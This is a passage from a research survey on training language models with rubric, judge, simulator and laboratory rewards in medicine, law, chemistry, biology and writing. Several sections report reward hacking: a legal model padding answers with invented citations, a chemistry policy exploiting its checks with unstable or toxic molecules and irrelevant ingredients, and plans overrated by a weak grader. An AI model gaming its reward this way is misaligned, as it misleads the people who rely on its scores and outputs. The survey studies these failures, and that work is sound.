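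A direct test could follow the design proposed in the previous section for comparing judges, but vary the training instead of the judge. One copy of a fine-tuned model would get no further training. Three others would train with the same amount of computing power, one on examination questions, one on rubrics, and one on rubrics with a fact checker. Physicians would then compare all four copies' replies to new cases, including some where the right response is to ask a question.

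The physicians would record dangerous errors, missing information and overall preference separately. Rubric training tends to make answers longer. The extra length could reveal which model wrote an answer and influence the physicians' preference, so researchers should repeat the comparison with the same length limit for all models.

The test would have to be much larger than Baichuan's. With the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and 80% power), about 200 pairs are enough to detect a 60–40 preference. But researchers would need about 1,060 answers from each model to detect a rise in dangerous errors from 5% to 8% of answers. If two physicians read each answer, comparing two models would require more than 4,200 assessments.

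If physicians preferred the rubric-trained model and found no increase in dangerous errors, the HealthBench gains would reflect better medical advice. If they preferred it but found more dangerous errors, the training would have made the advice more appealing but less safe. Testing the copy trained with a fact checker would show whether developers can avoid that trade-off.

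## Law, finance and other professional work

In law and finance, as in medicine, a central question is whether professionals find a model's work better when training raises its scores. There is less evidence on this than in medicine. Legal training studies have mostly used small models and tested them on examination questions or past court decisions. Professionals have written large benchmarks of realistic tasks, but a benchmark score doesn't show which training method produced it.

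### Why legal answers are hard to check

The right answer depends on the place and the date. Suppose a tenant asks how long they have to dispute a deduction from their deposit, and their city has just cut the deadline from 60 days to 30. A verifier using last year's reference answer will reward the wrong figure. If the tenant doesn't say where the flat is, the best reply may be to ask. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) encouraged the experts who wrote questions for *PRBench*, their benchmark of legal and financial tasks, to hint at the jurisdiction, partly to make the grading less subjective.

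A legal question can have more than one defensible answer. In a dispute over who pays for repainting a rented home, the landlord's lawyer might argue that the work repaired damage, and the tenant's lawyer that it covered ordinary wear. Both arguments can be competent, but a verifier with a single reference conclusion will mark one of them wrong.

Citations are easier to check because a program can look up whether a cited case exists. But a real case may have been overruled or may not support the argument.

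Even multiple-choice questions are difficult in this field. Law was among the weakest subjects in VeriFree's results on MMLU-Pro.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes checking the argument as well. A model would learn to translate law into formal logic, starting from expert translations, and a proof checker would supply the reward for GRPO. The proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from the formal rules, but not that those rules mean the same as the statute or that a charge for repainting was "reasonable".

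### Rewarding text that looks legal

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, deliberately trained a model on the surface features of legal writing. They used GRPO on Qwen3-8B with 476 questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. Every question had a yes-or-no answer. The reward was

reward = citations + 0.7 × legal terms + 0.3 × length

Each quantity is the number of standard deviations above or below the original model's average, limited to 3 in either direction. Correctness had no effect on the reward. The table shows results on 320 other questions.

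| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 50.0 | 7.2 |
| Responses that gave an answer in the required form (%) | 90.0 | 10.9 |
| Accuracy when the model answered (%) | 55.6 | 65.7 |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Average length (words) | 107 | 193 |

Accuracy collapsed because the model stopped giving answers. This may be partly because many responses ran out of space before reaching the answer, which the prompt asked for at the end. Responses were limited to 256 tokens and averaged 250 in the second half of training. The higher accuracy when the model did answer is based on only about 35 responses, so it is weak evidence that the model's legal ability survived.

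The team also checked the citations on a separate set of 84 questions. A program found 12 case names in the trained model's responses, and all 12 passed a test of whether they looked plausible. One was "Bowers v. Hardy", which resembles the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. The program had shortened some names, so the number of invented cases is unknown. Sahoo and Shenk recommend rewarding only citations that appear in a case database. This would remove the reward for invented cases, but a model could still earn reward by citing real cases that are irrelevant to the question.

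A small bonus for correct answers would not be enough either. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1, while responses late in training averaged about 1.0. The bonus would have to exceed about 2 before a short correct answer could score as high as a long response that never reaches a conclusion.

Developers are unlikely to use such a crude reward on purpose. But model judges also tend to score longer answers higher and to give credit for mentioning a topic, so a policy trained against a weak judge could also learn to write longer answers that mention more topics.

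### Training on examinations and past judgments

Three Chinese projects used more serious rewards. *Unilaw-R1* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on judicial examination questions. *LegalΔ* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2025) focused on predicting court decisions. *LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) trained separate models for the content, reasoning and style of legal texts. All three projects fine-tuned their models on examples before reinforcement learning, so the "after" scores reflect the effects of both stages. The table shows the gain within each row, but it can't be used to rank the projects because their tests differ.

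| Project | Starting model | What earned the reward | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unilaw-R1 | Qwen2.5 7B | Right option, correct format, and a judge's mark for reasoning | Examination questions and two sets of mixed legal tasks | 46.6% | 53.2% |
| LegalΔ | Qwen2.5 7B | Right answer, weighted by the confidence gained from reasoning | Judgment prediction, case analysis and calculation | 61.4% | 71.4% |
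| LegalΔ | Qwen2.5 14B | Same | Same | 64.2% | 72.2% |
| LexReward, content | Qwen3 8B | Score from a legal reward model | Judgment prediction, case analysis and calculation | 57.8% | 66.7% |
| LexReward, reasoning | Qwen3 8B | Same | Written analysis of civil cases | 53.6% | 56.4% |
| LexReward, style | Qwen3 8B | Same | Drafting in the style of a court | 3.1 out of 10 | 8.5 out of 10 |

Unilaw-R1's reward gave little weight to legal argument:

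reward = 0.9 × (1 if the answer is right) + 0.1 × (1 if the format is right) + 0.1 × (judge's mark of 0, 1 or 2)

A correctly formatted right answer with the worst possible reasoning scored 1.0, while a wrong answer with the best possible reasoning scored 0.3. Even so, the team reports that adding the judge's mark sped up training and improved accuracy.

Revising answers raised the score on the team's 800 examination questions more than training did. The trained model scored 39.5% with a single attempt, up from 29.9% before training. It reached 50.5% when it wrote several answers, one agent criticized them and another revised the weak ones. Model size also mattered, as a 32B model from the same family averaged 57.6% across the three tests without any legal training.

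LegalΔ's reward is related to the likelihood rewards described earlier. It multiplies the mark for correctness by

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.2 × gain))

The gain is how much the reasoning raises the average score the model gives the answer's tokens before converting scores into probabilities. A gain of 5 gives a multiplier of 0.73, no gain gives 0.50, and a loss of 5 gives 0.27. A right answer therefore gets a larger reward if the reasoning made the model more confident in it, and a wrong answer gets nothing from this part of the reward.

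With the 14B model, this multiplier raised the average score on five tasks from 70.5% to 73.5%. Nearly three-quarters of the gain came from predicting the length of prison sentences. On legal tests outside the training tasks, the whole training procedure added only about 2 points for either model.

Predicted court judgments are easy to grade because the actual decisions are on record. But a three-year sentence shows only what one court decided, and another court might have given two years for the same offense. A model that predicts sentences well has learned how courts behave, but a client also needs to know which arguments might change the outcome.

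LexReward comes closest to legal drafting. Its rubrics are based on definitions of a good response that legal experts helped write. For style, a program measured how closely a text resembled 1,000 real Chinese judgments in features such as legal vocabulary and sentence length. A language model graded the content without a reference answer. LexReward used the rubric scores to build pairs of better and worse responses, then trained a separate reward model for each aspect of quality.

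Reinforcement learning with these reward models raised the content score by 6.0 points over fine-tuning alone, but raised the reasoning score by only 0.4. A simpler reward for correct final answers raised the content score by 0.2 points and lowered the reasoning score by 0.7. These results support rewarding more than the final answer, but they don't show that the reward model has to be specific to law. When used to pick the best of five answers, Skywork, a general preference reward model, did slightly better than the legal reward model on content (68.0% against 66.3%) and almost as well on reasoning. The main comparison doesn't include a policy trained with Skywork.

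### What professionals wrote for PRBench and ProfBench

PRBench (Scale AI) and ProfBench (Wang, Jung and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) test work closer to what professionals do. In both, experts wrote the tasks and the weighted criteria, and a language model grades each answer against them.

| | PRBench | ProfBench |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Law and finance | Finance, consulting, physics and chemistry |
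| Tasks | 1,100 | 80 |
| Experts who wrote them | 182 | 38 |
| Criteria per task | 10 to 30 | About 15 to 60 |
| Agreement between experts when grading (kappa) | 0.589 | 0.912 |
| Best overall model in the 2025 paper's main results | 50% in law, 51% in finance | 64% in finance, 80% in consulting |

Everyone who wrote PRBench's legal tasks had a law degree. They based the tasks on questions that they, their colleagues or their clients would ask, and almost half of the legal questions are written as if by someone without legal training. Grading criteria can have negative weights, for example for discussing a section of the tax code that doesn't apply.

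A separate group of experts agreed with 93.9% of PRBench's criteria. Agreement was weaker when two experts graded the same answers, with a kappa of 0.589. Kappa corrects for chance, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that professionals can agree on what to look for and still disagree about whether an answer contains it. GPT-4.1's agreement with the experts was 0.605, about the same as their agreement with each other. A model judge can apply these criteria about as consistently as a second expert, at least to answers from models that haven't trained against that judge.

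ProfBench did not let its task writers use language models, and they spent 10 to 20 hours on each task. Reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage. This careful editing may partly explain the much higher agreement. Another reason may be that ProfBench has no legal tasks, but the benchmarks differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of law.

Models applied the criteria more accurately in some fields than in others, even though agreement between people was high. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate judge Wang and colleagues tested, scored 82.6 on consulting but 71.9 on finance, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the experts. Training on such rubrics would give a noisier reward in finance than in consulting.

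Models have improved since 2025. Scale Labs ranks Muse Spark 1.3 first on PRBench, with 61.6% in law and 59.5% in finance. On Vals AI's *LegalBench* leaderboard, Claude Fable 5 led with 88.6% in October 2026, and the top nine models were within 1.6 points. PRBench and LegalBench scores measure different things, but PRBench leaves more room to distinguish strong models. On NVIDIA's ProfBench leaderboard, updated in June 2026, the tenth-ranked model scored 61.3%. This version omits the background documents used in the paper and gives models only the prompt, so its scores aren't comparable with the paper's.

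Web search did not reliably improve models' scores on PRBench's hardest legal questions. In 2025 tests, it raised o3's score from 35.2% to 39.8% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 29.7% to 25.5%. Akyürek and colleagues found that the models that did worse with search relied too much on outside sources instead of giving a coherent answer.

### Turning 100 expert judgments into a reward

Experts can't grade every response in a training run, so Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tried to make a small number of their judgments go further. The team works at the investment company Vanguard. It trained a 1.7B model to rewrite a user's question as a better search query:

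1. Experts graded about 100 rewritten questions from 0 to 2 and explained their grades.
2. The team turned the explanations into a rubric with four criteria: keeping the user's meaning (weight 0.35), keeping important names and details (0.25), being specific (0.25) and being well formed (0.15).
3. They checked that a judge using the rubric ranked rewrites as the experts did.
4. They trained the model with GRPO, using a weighted average of the rubric score and a score for the search results.

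Suppose a rewrite gets 2 out of 2 for both meaning and form, and 1 out of 2 for each of the other two criteria. Its rubric score is 0.35 + 0.125 + 0.125 + 0.15 = 0.75. If the search results score 0.40 and have a weight of 0.70, the reward is 0.70 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.75, or about 0.51.

The team calls this a dense reward because it takes many values, while a pass-or-fail reward often gives every rewrite in a group the same score. If each rewrite has a 10% chance of success, all eight in a group will fail 43% of the time, and GRPO gets no training signal from them. The table shows how often scores differed within a group and how often the first three search results contained an answer.

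| Method | Groups with different scores (%) | Answer in first three results (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original question, no rewriting | – | 71.9 |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 6.5 | 68.0 |
| Graded reward for search results only | 41.4 | 71.9 |
| Graded reward plus expert rubric | 44.6 | 74.0 |

Training with the rubric to rewrite questions improved results by 2.1 points over using the original question. It scored 6 points higher than training with the pass-or-fail reward, which did worse than leaving the question unchanged. Two judges not used in training also rated the final answers slightly higher with the rubric.

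Despite the financial setting, the team used general questions from Natural Questions, a public dataset, with 79,000 for training and 9,000 for testing. The criteria also describe good search queries in general and contain no financial knowledge. A language model might have written a similar rubric without the experts, but the experiment did not test this.

### Developers' claims and what they measured

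Developers' descriptions of these systems sometimes go beyond what they tested. The Unilaw-R1 paper describes its model as supporting interpretable legal decisions, but acknowledges that its evaluation did not include a step-by-step analysis of the model's legal reasoning. Bansal and colleagues expect their method to extend to law and medicine, but did not test it in either field. DeepSeek's blind office test included legal and financial tasks but, as noted earlier, can't isolate the effect of training.

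### A test with practicing lawyers

The blinded test proposed for medicine would work here too, with practicing lawyers comparing the same model's answers from before and after training. The fact checker would also confirm that each citation exists and supports the point. Each question would state the place and date, except for some that leave out one or both, where the model should ask for what is missing. Lawyers would see only questions from jurisdictions where they practice.

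Lawyers can reasonably disagree, so they should record separately whether the advice is defensible and whether they would give it themselves. They should also list misstatements of the law, missed deadlines and misused cases.

When lawyers disagree, the test also needs more pairs of answers. Suppose the trained model gives the better answer 60% of the time, and a lawyer recognizes it 80% of the time. Lawyers will then prefer the trained model in 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of comparisons. Detecting that preference takes about 540 pairs, compared with about 200 if the lawyers were always right.

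Financial professionals could judge investment memos in the same way. Investment returns would be a poor substitute for their judgment, because an investment can make or lose money whether the advice was good or bad.

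## Natural sciences: simulators, measurements and research plans

In the natural sciences, the best test of an answer is often an experiment, but experiments can take days or years, so developers look for faster checks. A program can count the atoms in a proposed molecule, and a trained model can predict how well the molecule dissolves. A database may hold the result of an experiment that someone has already done. None of these can check a plan for a new study, so developers have a judge grade it. A gain in score therefore means more when the check closely tracks what would happen in a laboratory.

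### Chemistry problems that a program can check

*Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes ether0, a 24B model from the research organization FutureHouse. The model answers questions with a molecule or a reaction written in SMILES, a text code for chemical structures in which ethanol is "CCO". The training data contained 640,730 problems. The table shows some of the tasks.

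| Task | Problems | How the answer is checked |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a molecule with a given formula | 18,738 | A program counts the atoms |
| Change a molecule so that it dissolves more or less easily | 115,977 | A trained model predicts solubility, and a program checks the other constraints |
| Propose a one-step reaction that makes a given molecule | 67,252 | A program looks up whether the ingredients are for sale, and a trained model predicts the product |
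| Predict the main product of a reaction | 61,205 | Exact match with the recorded product |
| Choose the molecule with a given property | About 16,000 | Match with the measured answer |

The properties in the last row include scent, toxicity and whether a molecule can pass from the blood into the brain. No program can calculate these accurately, so the team wrote multiple-choice questions from existing measurements.

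The reward for a response was

reward = (1 if the format is correct, otherwise 0) × (1 if the answer passes the check, otherwise 0)

Many of the problems have several right answers. If the formula is C₂H₆O, for example, both ethanol and dimethyl ether pass.

Training had four stages:

1. The team fine-tuned the model on 14,021 examples of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, which another model had shortened. They kept examples with wrong answers, because R1 was right less than 1% of the time on many tasks.
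2. They trained seven specialists with GRPO, each on one task or a group of related tasks.
3. They fine-tuned a single model on about 186,000 responses from the specialists.
4. They trained this model on all the tasks together with GRPO, using 384 high-end GPUs for four days.

The finished ether0 model beat chemistry models and general models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, on every task without multiple-choice options. In reaction prediction, it reached 70% accuracy after training on 46,000 examples. The Molecular Transformer, a specialized model trained on almost 480,000 reactions, scored 64.1% on the same test, and below 30% when the team retrained it on ether0's smaller dataset. But ether0 started from a language model that had probably been trained on a lot of chemistry text, so it did not learn from those 46,000 examples alone.

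On multiple-choice questions, ether0 scored 50.1% and o1 scored 52.2%. These questions made up only about 2.5% of the training problems, which may explain the weaker result.

ether0 also outperformed four human chemists, but this comparison says little about chemists at work. They could use software to draw molecules but could not search databases, and the team left out questions that the chemists considered impossible without tools.

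Another version of the model, trained on the same answers with the reasoning removed, did worse on most tasks. The difference was large for molecular formulas, but reasoning had no clear benefit for changing solubility.

### Loopholes in the chemistry rewards

The policy satisfied these checks with molecules that chemists would not want. When a formula contained many oxygen atoms, it joined them into peroxides, which are often unstable. To make a molecule more soluble, it added hydrazines, many of which are toxic. Narayanan and colleagues tried hand-written rules, trained models and a standard score for drug-like molecules, but the policy could exploit these too.

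To solve this, the team broke each proposed molecule into its rings and small groups of neighboring atoms. A molecule passed only if every piece appeared in molecules from their source data. This prevents many tricks, but it also rejects any new kind of ring, even one a chemist could make. The team used the same check in the final tests, which probably favored ether0 because the other models had not trained against the check.

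The policy's answers still contained too many nitro groups, which are common in chemistry but undesirable in drugs. For the last 50 steps of training, the team therefore raised the reward from 1 to 2 for correct answers that avoided nitro groups and similar features.

The reaction-planning task also had loopholes. In an interview for Latent Space's *Automating Science*, Andrew White, one of the project's leaders, said the policy added nitrogen gas to its list of ingredients, which could be purchased but took no part in the reaction. The policy also used simple acid-base reactions that moved a single atom. White built a large catalog of purchasable compounds to close these loopholes.

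The reward also did not depend on the reasoning, which got worse as accuracy rose. It began to include invented chemicals and text in other alphabets. When the team filtered out responses containing Arabic script before the third stage, the policy switched to Cyrillic in the fourth.

The reaction-planning reward uses the Molecular Transformer to check whether a proposed reaction makes the right product, but that model was right on only 64.1% of the reaction prediction test. A policy can therefore be rewarded for a reaction that would fail in the lab. More than a quarter of ether0's training problems depend on a trained model's prediction in this way.

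### Using a simulator's predictions as the reward

In biology, developers can rarely calculate the right answer. A typical question is whether reducing the activity of the gene AARS in a line of liver cancer cells will change the activity of another gene, ATAD2B. An experiment can answer this, but running one for every training question would be slow and expensive. Istrate, Milletari and colleagues, in *rbio1*, used a small neural network as a simulator instead:

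1. The team trained the network on experimental results from three human cell lines.
2. For a fourth cell line, the network estimated the probability that changing one gene would affect another.
3. The policy, a 3B language model, reasoned about the same question and answered yes or no.
4. The policy's reward was the probability that the network gave to its answer, plus smaller rewards for the right format and for mentioning the genes.

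If the network gives an effect a probability of 0.8, "yes" earns 0.8 and "no" earns 0.2.

The table compares this version with one rewarded for matching recorded experiments. F1, for which a perfect score is 1, combines the share of predicted effects that are real with the share of real effects that the model finds.

| Model | F1 | Real effects found (%) | False alarms (% of pairs with no effect) |
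|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.231 | 52.9 | 48.5 |
| Rewarded by the simulator | 0.669 | 80.7 | 9.8 |
| Rewarded by recorded experiments | 0.750 | 82.7 | 6.1 |
| SUMMER, an earlier method | 0.695 | 62.6 | 2.8 |

The experimental version had an advantage because it trained on results from all four cell lines. When neither version trained on the test cell line's results, their F1 scores were close. An instruction to reason through each step raised the simulator version's F1 to 0.714, above SUMMER's.

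Istrate and colleagues describe this as training without additional experimental data. The simulator had to learn from experiments, so the method still needs experimental results, though it gets more use out of existing ones.

The simulator's mistakes limit what the policy can learn, because the policy gets the most reward for giving whichever answer the simulator rates as more likely, even when the simulator is wrong. As with model judges, consistent mistakes do more harm than random ones. If the simulator overestimates the effects of a certain family of genes, the policy will learn to do the same.

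GRPO's normalization also discards the simulator's confidence. If two responses answer "yes", two answer "no" and all four earn the same additional rewards, the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the simulator gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 or 0.99, so a near guess affects the policy as much as a confident prediction.

Biohub's *Reasoning with cells*, an article from the model's developers, acknowledges that such rewards could produce an inaccurate model. The developers checked for this by comparing the model with other language models, which it outperformed. A more direct test would measure how often the model repeats the simulator's wrong answers.

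Simulators based on physics can mislead a policy too. White points out that researchers have to simulate water at 330 kelvin, about 57°C, to reproduce its behavior at room temperature. Real catalysts, with their impurities and irregular surfaces, are often too complicated to simulate well.

Developers have also used predictions in place of experiments in AI research. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), a policy proposes ways to improve a model. Testing each proposal would require a training run, so a second language model uses records of earlier experiments to predict the gain. Repeating an old proposal can earn a high predicted gain without adding new information, so repeated proposals receive a lower reward than all other valid ones.

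### Rewards from laboratory measurements

New laboratory measurements avoid the simulator's errors, but training needs a very large number of them. In its final training stage, ether0 produced 3,072 responses per step for 434 steps, or about 1.3 million in total. A laboratory testing 1,000 molecules a day would need more than three and a half years to test that many.

Using recorded measurements takes far fewer resources. They provide the reward for ether0's reaction predictions and for the experimental version of rbio1, and a model such as *SCI-Verifier* (2025) can compare more complex scientific answers with a reference. But a database covers only what someone has already tried, so if the policy proposes a new molecule, there is no recorded measurement to check it against.

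*Toward Controlling Biology with Language* (2026) studies how much developers can learn from such an archive. It examines xenobots, tiny moving structures made of frog cells, that researchers stimulated with a single electrical pulse of varying length. The study separates behaviors that depend on the pulse from those that occur equally often regardless of it. Without this step, a policy could earn rewards for behavior it did not cause. The study also tests whether a language model's scores of a xenobot's behavior, based on plots, agree with independent measurements.

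Several companies are building automated laboratories to produce new results. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality*, Periodic Labs and Radical AI believe the scientific literature contains too little good experimental data to train models for physics and chemistry. Both plan to use the results of physical experiments as the reward. Lila Sciences' *LILA's ADVANCED AI* also describes a network of laboratories that provides rewards for training.

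Delayed results complicate the training method as well as the schedule. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Frontier Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, 2026), a researcher at Periodic Labs explains that training has to cope with "very stale" samples when rewards come from simulations or laboratories. Suppose an experiment takes two days and the policy updates every ten minutes. By the time the result arrives, the policy has changed 288 times and might no longer propose that experiment.

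A common correction gives each result the weight

weight = (current probability of the response) ÷ (its probability when the policy wrote it)

This works poorly if the policy has changed a lot. If each token in a 1,000-token response has become 1% less probable, the weight is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, and the result has almost no effect.

Faster measurements help. In Latent Space's *The Lab of the Future Should Feel Like a Data Center*, Lila's scientists describe redesigning a measurement of how materials absorb gas to run about 2,500 times faster. Biology is harder to speed up because cells need time to make proteins. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) says that much of the independence of automated laboratories comes from schedulers, calibrated instruments and error-handling software, not from the language model.

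A policy can also exploit a real measurement. Suppose the reward is the brightness of a sample that is meant to glow when a drug binds to a protein. A compound that glows by itself would earn a high reward without binding to anything. Chemists therefore retest promising compounds with a different method, but each retest adds cost and delay.

No published experiment appears to compare a model trained on new laboratory results with the same model trained without them. Lila's scientists say that a model suggested catalysts that an expert dismissed as stupid, and that these became the best the company had made. This could be a scientific advance, but without such a comparison it is weak evidence about the effect of the training.

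### Research plans graded against published papers

For the study of a gut bacterium and Parkinson's disease, the laboratory result would come far too late to guide training. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, instead took research goals and grading criteria from published papers:

1. A language model read each paper and wrote up to three research goals, each with 15 criteria for a good plan and a reference plan.
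2. Another model selected the best goal and its ten best criteria.
3. The policy, a 30B version of Qwen3, read only the goal and wrote a plan.
4. A frozen copy of the same model graded the plan, using the criteria and the reference plan.

The copy never changed during training. It could act as a grader because it had information from the paper that the policy did not have. The team also gave it seven general guidelines, such as avoiding vague proposals and unnecessary cost. A plan met a criterion only if the relevant part broke none of the guidelines. The reward was

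reward = (criteria met ÷ total criteria) − (1 if the plan breaks the format rules, otherwise 0)

The format rules limited plans to 750 words. A plan that meets seven of ten criteria earns 0.7 if it keeps to the limit and −0.3 if it doesn't.

The team trained one model on goals from 6,872 machine learning papers and had 25 experts compare its plans with the original model's. Three experts assessed the plans for each of 100 goals and had 45 minutes per assessment. The table shows how often they preferred the trained model's plans.

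| Question | Trained model preferred (%) |
|---|---|
| Which plan is more useful overall? | 70.0 |
| Which better meets the requirements? | 77.1 |
| Which investigates more thoroughly? | 72.5 |
| Which would lead to better results? | 73.4 |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7 |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4 |

This is stronger evidence than most rubric studies provide, because people who knew the field read the plans. The word limit also makes it less likely that they simply preferred longer answers. The average overall rating rose modestly, from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. The lower marks for clarity and feasibility suggest that training made the plans more thorough but also more complicated. For the gut bacterium study, for example, the trained model might add several useful control groups that make the study too expensive to run.

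Goel and colleagues traced this weakness to the grader. As training went on, the frozen copy gave the plans higher marks for using time and money efficiently, while Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, gave them lower marks. After about 120 steps, the overall scores also diverged, with the frozen copy's still rising but Claude's no longer doing so. Later plans contained superfluous details that may have led the weaker grader to overrate them. The team therefore used the model from step 100. They point out that developers of the most capable models would have no stronger model to check against and would need human experts. In the science runs of the study of weak and strong rubric judges, weak judges also credited many false improvements.

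Part of the reward may be too easy to earn. In one example from the training method, the goal asks for a "fully automated" system, and a criterion requires the system to be fully automated. *PaperGym* criticizes methods that draw the question and the criteria from the same content, because a policy can earn rewards by paraphrasing the question.

A test with a smaller 4B policy also shows the limits of the scores. Claude judged that the trained policy's plans met 29.7% of the criteria, while the reference plans based on the published papers met 24.1%. The small model probably hadn't found better methods than the papers. The reference plans were summaries that left out important details, so the policy could outscore them by being more specific.

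The team also trained models on medical papers and on preprints from eight quantitative subjects. The paper's summary reports relative gains of 12% to 22%, but three language models graded these plans and no medical researchers took part. On the machine learning plans, the three models' majority verdict agreed only weakly with the experts' verdict (kappa of 0.297). The medical model also improved by 15% on machine learning goals, which suggests that it learned some general features of good plans, or of plans that the grading models score highly.

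Expert preference is also an imperfect check on scientific ideas. White reports that training on people's preferences between hypotheses did not work, because the raters responded to tone and practical detail instead of what would follow if the hypothesis were true.

### Better answers and new scientific ability

Rubric training, as described earlier, improved answers to exam questions on GPQA. ether0's reaction predictions are stronger evidence of scientific skill, because the reference answers came from real experiments and a specialized model did worse. In an early run without worked examples, the policy also went from never planning a reaction that passed the automatic check to sometimes doing so. This suggests that training can do more than improve the format of answers the model could already give.

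But predicting a recorded result is different from discovering something new. This caveat also applies to rbio1, which its team tested on experiments biologists had already done. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning improved results on familiar kinds of problems and weakened them on unfamiliar ones, while reinforcement learning could recover some of the loss. A test on familiar problems can therefore overstate what a model has learned. Goel and colleagues suggest that their own training may mostly have brought out planning abilities the model already had.

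Researchers could test whether training gives a model new ability in chemistry by having it propose molecules, before and after training, for goals that no one has yet met. Chemists would make and measure the molecules without knowing which version proposed them, and would count any they could not make as failures. If 10% of the original model's molecules succeeded and 30% of the trained model's did, about 60 molecules from each would usually be enough to detect the difference. If the rates were 20% and 30%, they would need about 290 from each.

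The test should also include a simple search program that tries many small changes to a molecule and keeps the version with the best predicted properties. If this program does as well as the trained model, the useful knowledge was already in the predictor.

Machine learning is a practical field for testing research plans because its experiments run on computers. Researchers could carry out both models' plans for each goal with the same budget, then compare the results with the experts' predictions. If the plans that experts prefer usually lead to better results, expert judgment would be a reasonable guide in slower fields, such as research on Parkinson's disease. If they don't, a reward that perfectly matched the experts' preferences could still train a model to write convincing plans that fail.

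## Creative, long-form and persuasive writing

Researchers can eventually test a research plan by carrying it out, but they can only test a story on its readers. The value of a writing reward therefore depends on whether experienced readers and writers agree with it. Most published win rates for writing are based on language models' judgments, and DeepSeek doesn't say who or what chose the winners in its large writing comparisons. Researchers can test persuasive writing more directly, by measuring whether it changed someone's mind.

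### Judges that prefer machine prose

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) removed one section, such as the introduction, from each of a set of well-regarded computer science papers and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. A judge compared the replacement with the original, seeing the two versions in both orders. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol each served as writer and as judge. The judges preferred the machine-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the pairing of writer and judge.

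Rubrics strengthened the preference for machine-written introductions. When GPT-5.6 wrote the grading criteria for each paper, the machine-written introduction scored higher every time. The criteria listed claims, methods and results that the introduction should convey, so they favored one that summarized the whole paper. An expert's introduction leaves many of those details for later and loses marks for each one.

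The experiment assumes that the published section is better than its replacement. No independent readers compared the two, so some of the replacements may have been better.

Model judges also tend to favor model-written fiction. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) reports that language models prefer their own writing to that of Nobel Prize winners. In *POLARIS* (2026), Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade stories from published anthologies and stories by several models. It gave the human stories an average of 68.7 and its own 72.4. For requests of 8,000 to 12,000 words, though, the human stories scored 71.4 and GPT-5.4's only 59.5. Tests on short pieces can therefore miss a large weakness in long-form writing.

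The disagreement may arise because text that is hard for people to read isn't necessarily hard for a judge model. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) found that frontier models overuse constructions that people find harder to process, including rare word sequences and nouns turned into verbs. Judges' scores may also depend too little on the answer itself. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, could partly predict judges' scores from the rubric alone. Judges often gave the same verdict even when the team reversed the answer or the criterion.

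### Rewards for length, rank and plot

*LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses three rewards to train a 32B model to write very long texts. The length reward is highest when a text's length falls within a target range for the prompt. A preference reward model scores quality, and the third reward checks the format and penalizes repetition. The team calculates a separate advantage for each reward and averages the three. This prevents the reward with the widest spread of scores from dominating the others, though normalization can still magnify trivial differences.

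Later tests of LongWriter-Zero gave conflicting results. In *Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026), four experts scored anonymized texts on many subjects, and it got 0.684 to Qwen3-8B's 0.592. But Rajendhran and colleagues ranked it last of 15 on stories, and found that it overshot the requested length and repeated itself heavily. Their test used only fiction and had a model as the judge, so both results could be right.

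Instead of giving absolute scores, Writing-Zero picks one of the policy's own stories at random as a reference and has a judge compare the rest of the group with it. The Open Rubric System took its comparison method from Writing-Zero. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), which describes a storytelling project at Alibaba, also uses this method. A story earns +1 if the judge prefers it to the reference and −1 if the judge prefers the reference.

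The standard rises as the policy improves, so the policy can't outgrow it. But if the judge is consistent, half of the stories will beat a random reference on average, however good or bad they all are. The training reward therefore stays near zero, and developers can't use it to measure progress. In a group of eight, the reference also has a one-in-four chance of being the best or worst story, in which case the other seven all earn the same reward.

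Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, use real books instead of a judge. The policy reads information about the story so far and writes a plan for the next chapter. A fixed copy of the model then calculates the perplexity of the chapter that the author actually wrote, with and without the plan. The reward depends on

improvement = 100 × (1 − perplexity with the plan ÷ perplexity without it)

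If a plan lowers the perplexity of the author's chapter from 12.0 to 11.7, the improvement is 2.5%. In the experiments described earlier, likelihood rewards for long answers led policies to stop reasoning. This design discourages that, because an empty plan leaves the perplexity unchanged and the policy can't raise the reward by memorizing the chapter's wording in its answers. Human readers preferred the chapters written from the trained model's plans on almost all the qualities they rated, most clearly in science fiction and fantasy. The reward still treats one author's chapter as the target, so a plan for an equally good but different chapter may earn nothing.

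### A judge trained on screenwriters' choices

Alibaba started with more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations, each with a professional screenwriter's choice between the two. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an analysis of each pair, and the team kept about 1,400 analyses that picked the same continuation as the screenwriter regardless of which was shown first. They fine-tuned a judge model on these analyses, then trained it with reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs and on other pairs where several models agreed on the better continuation.

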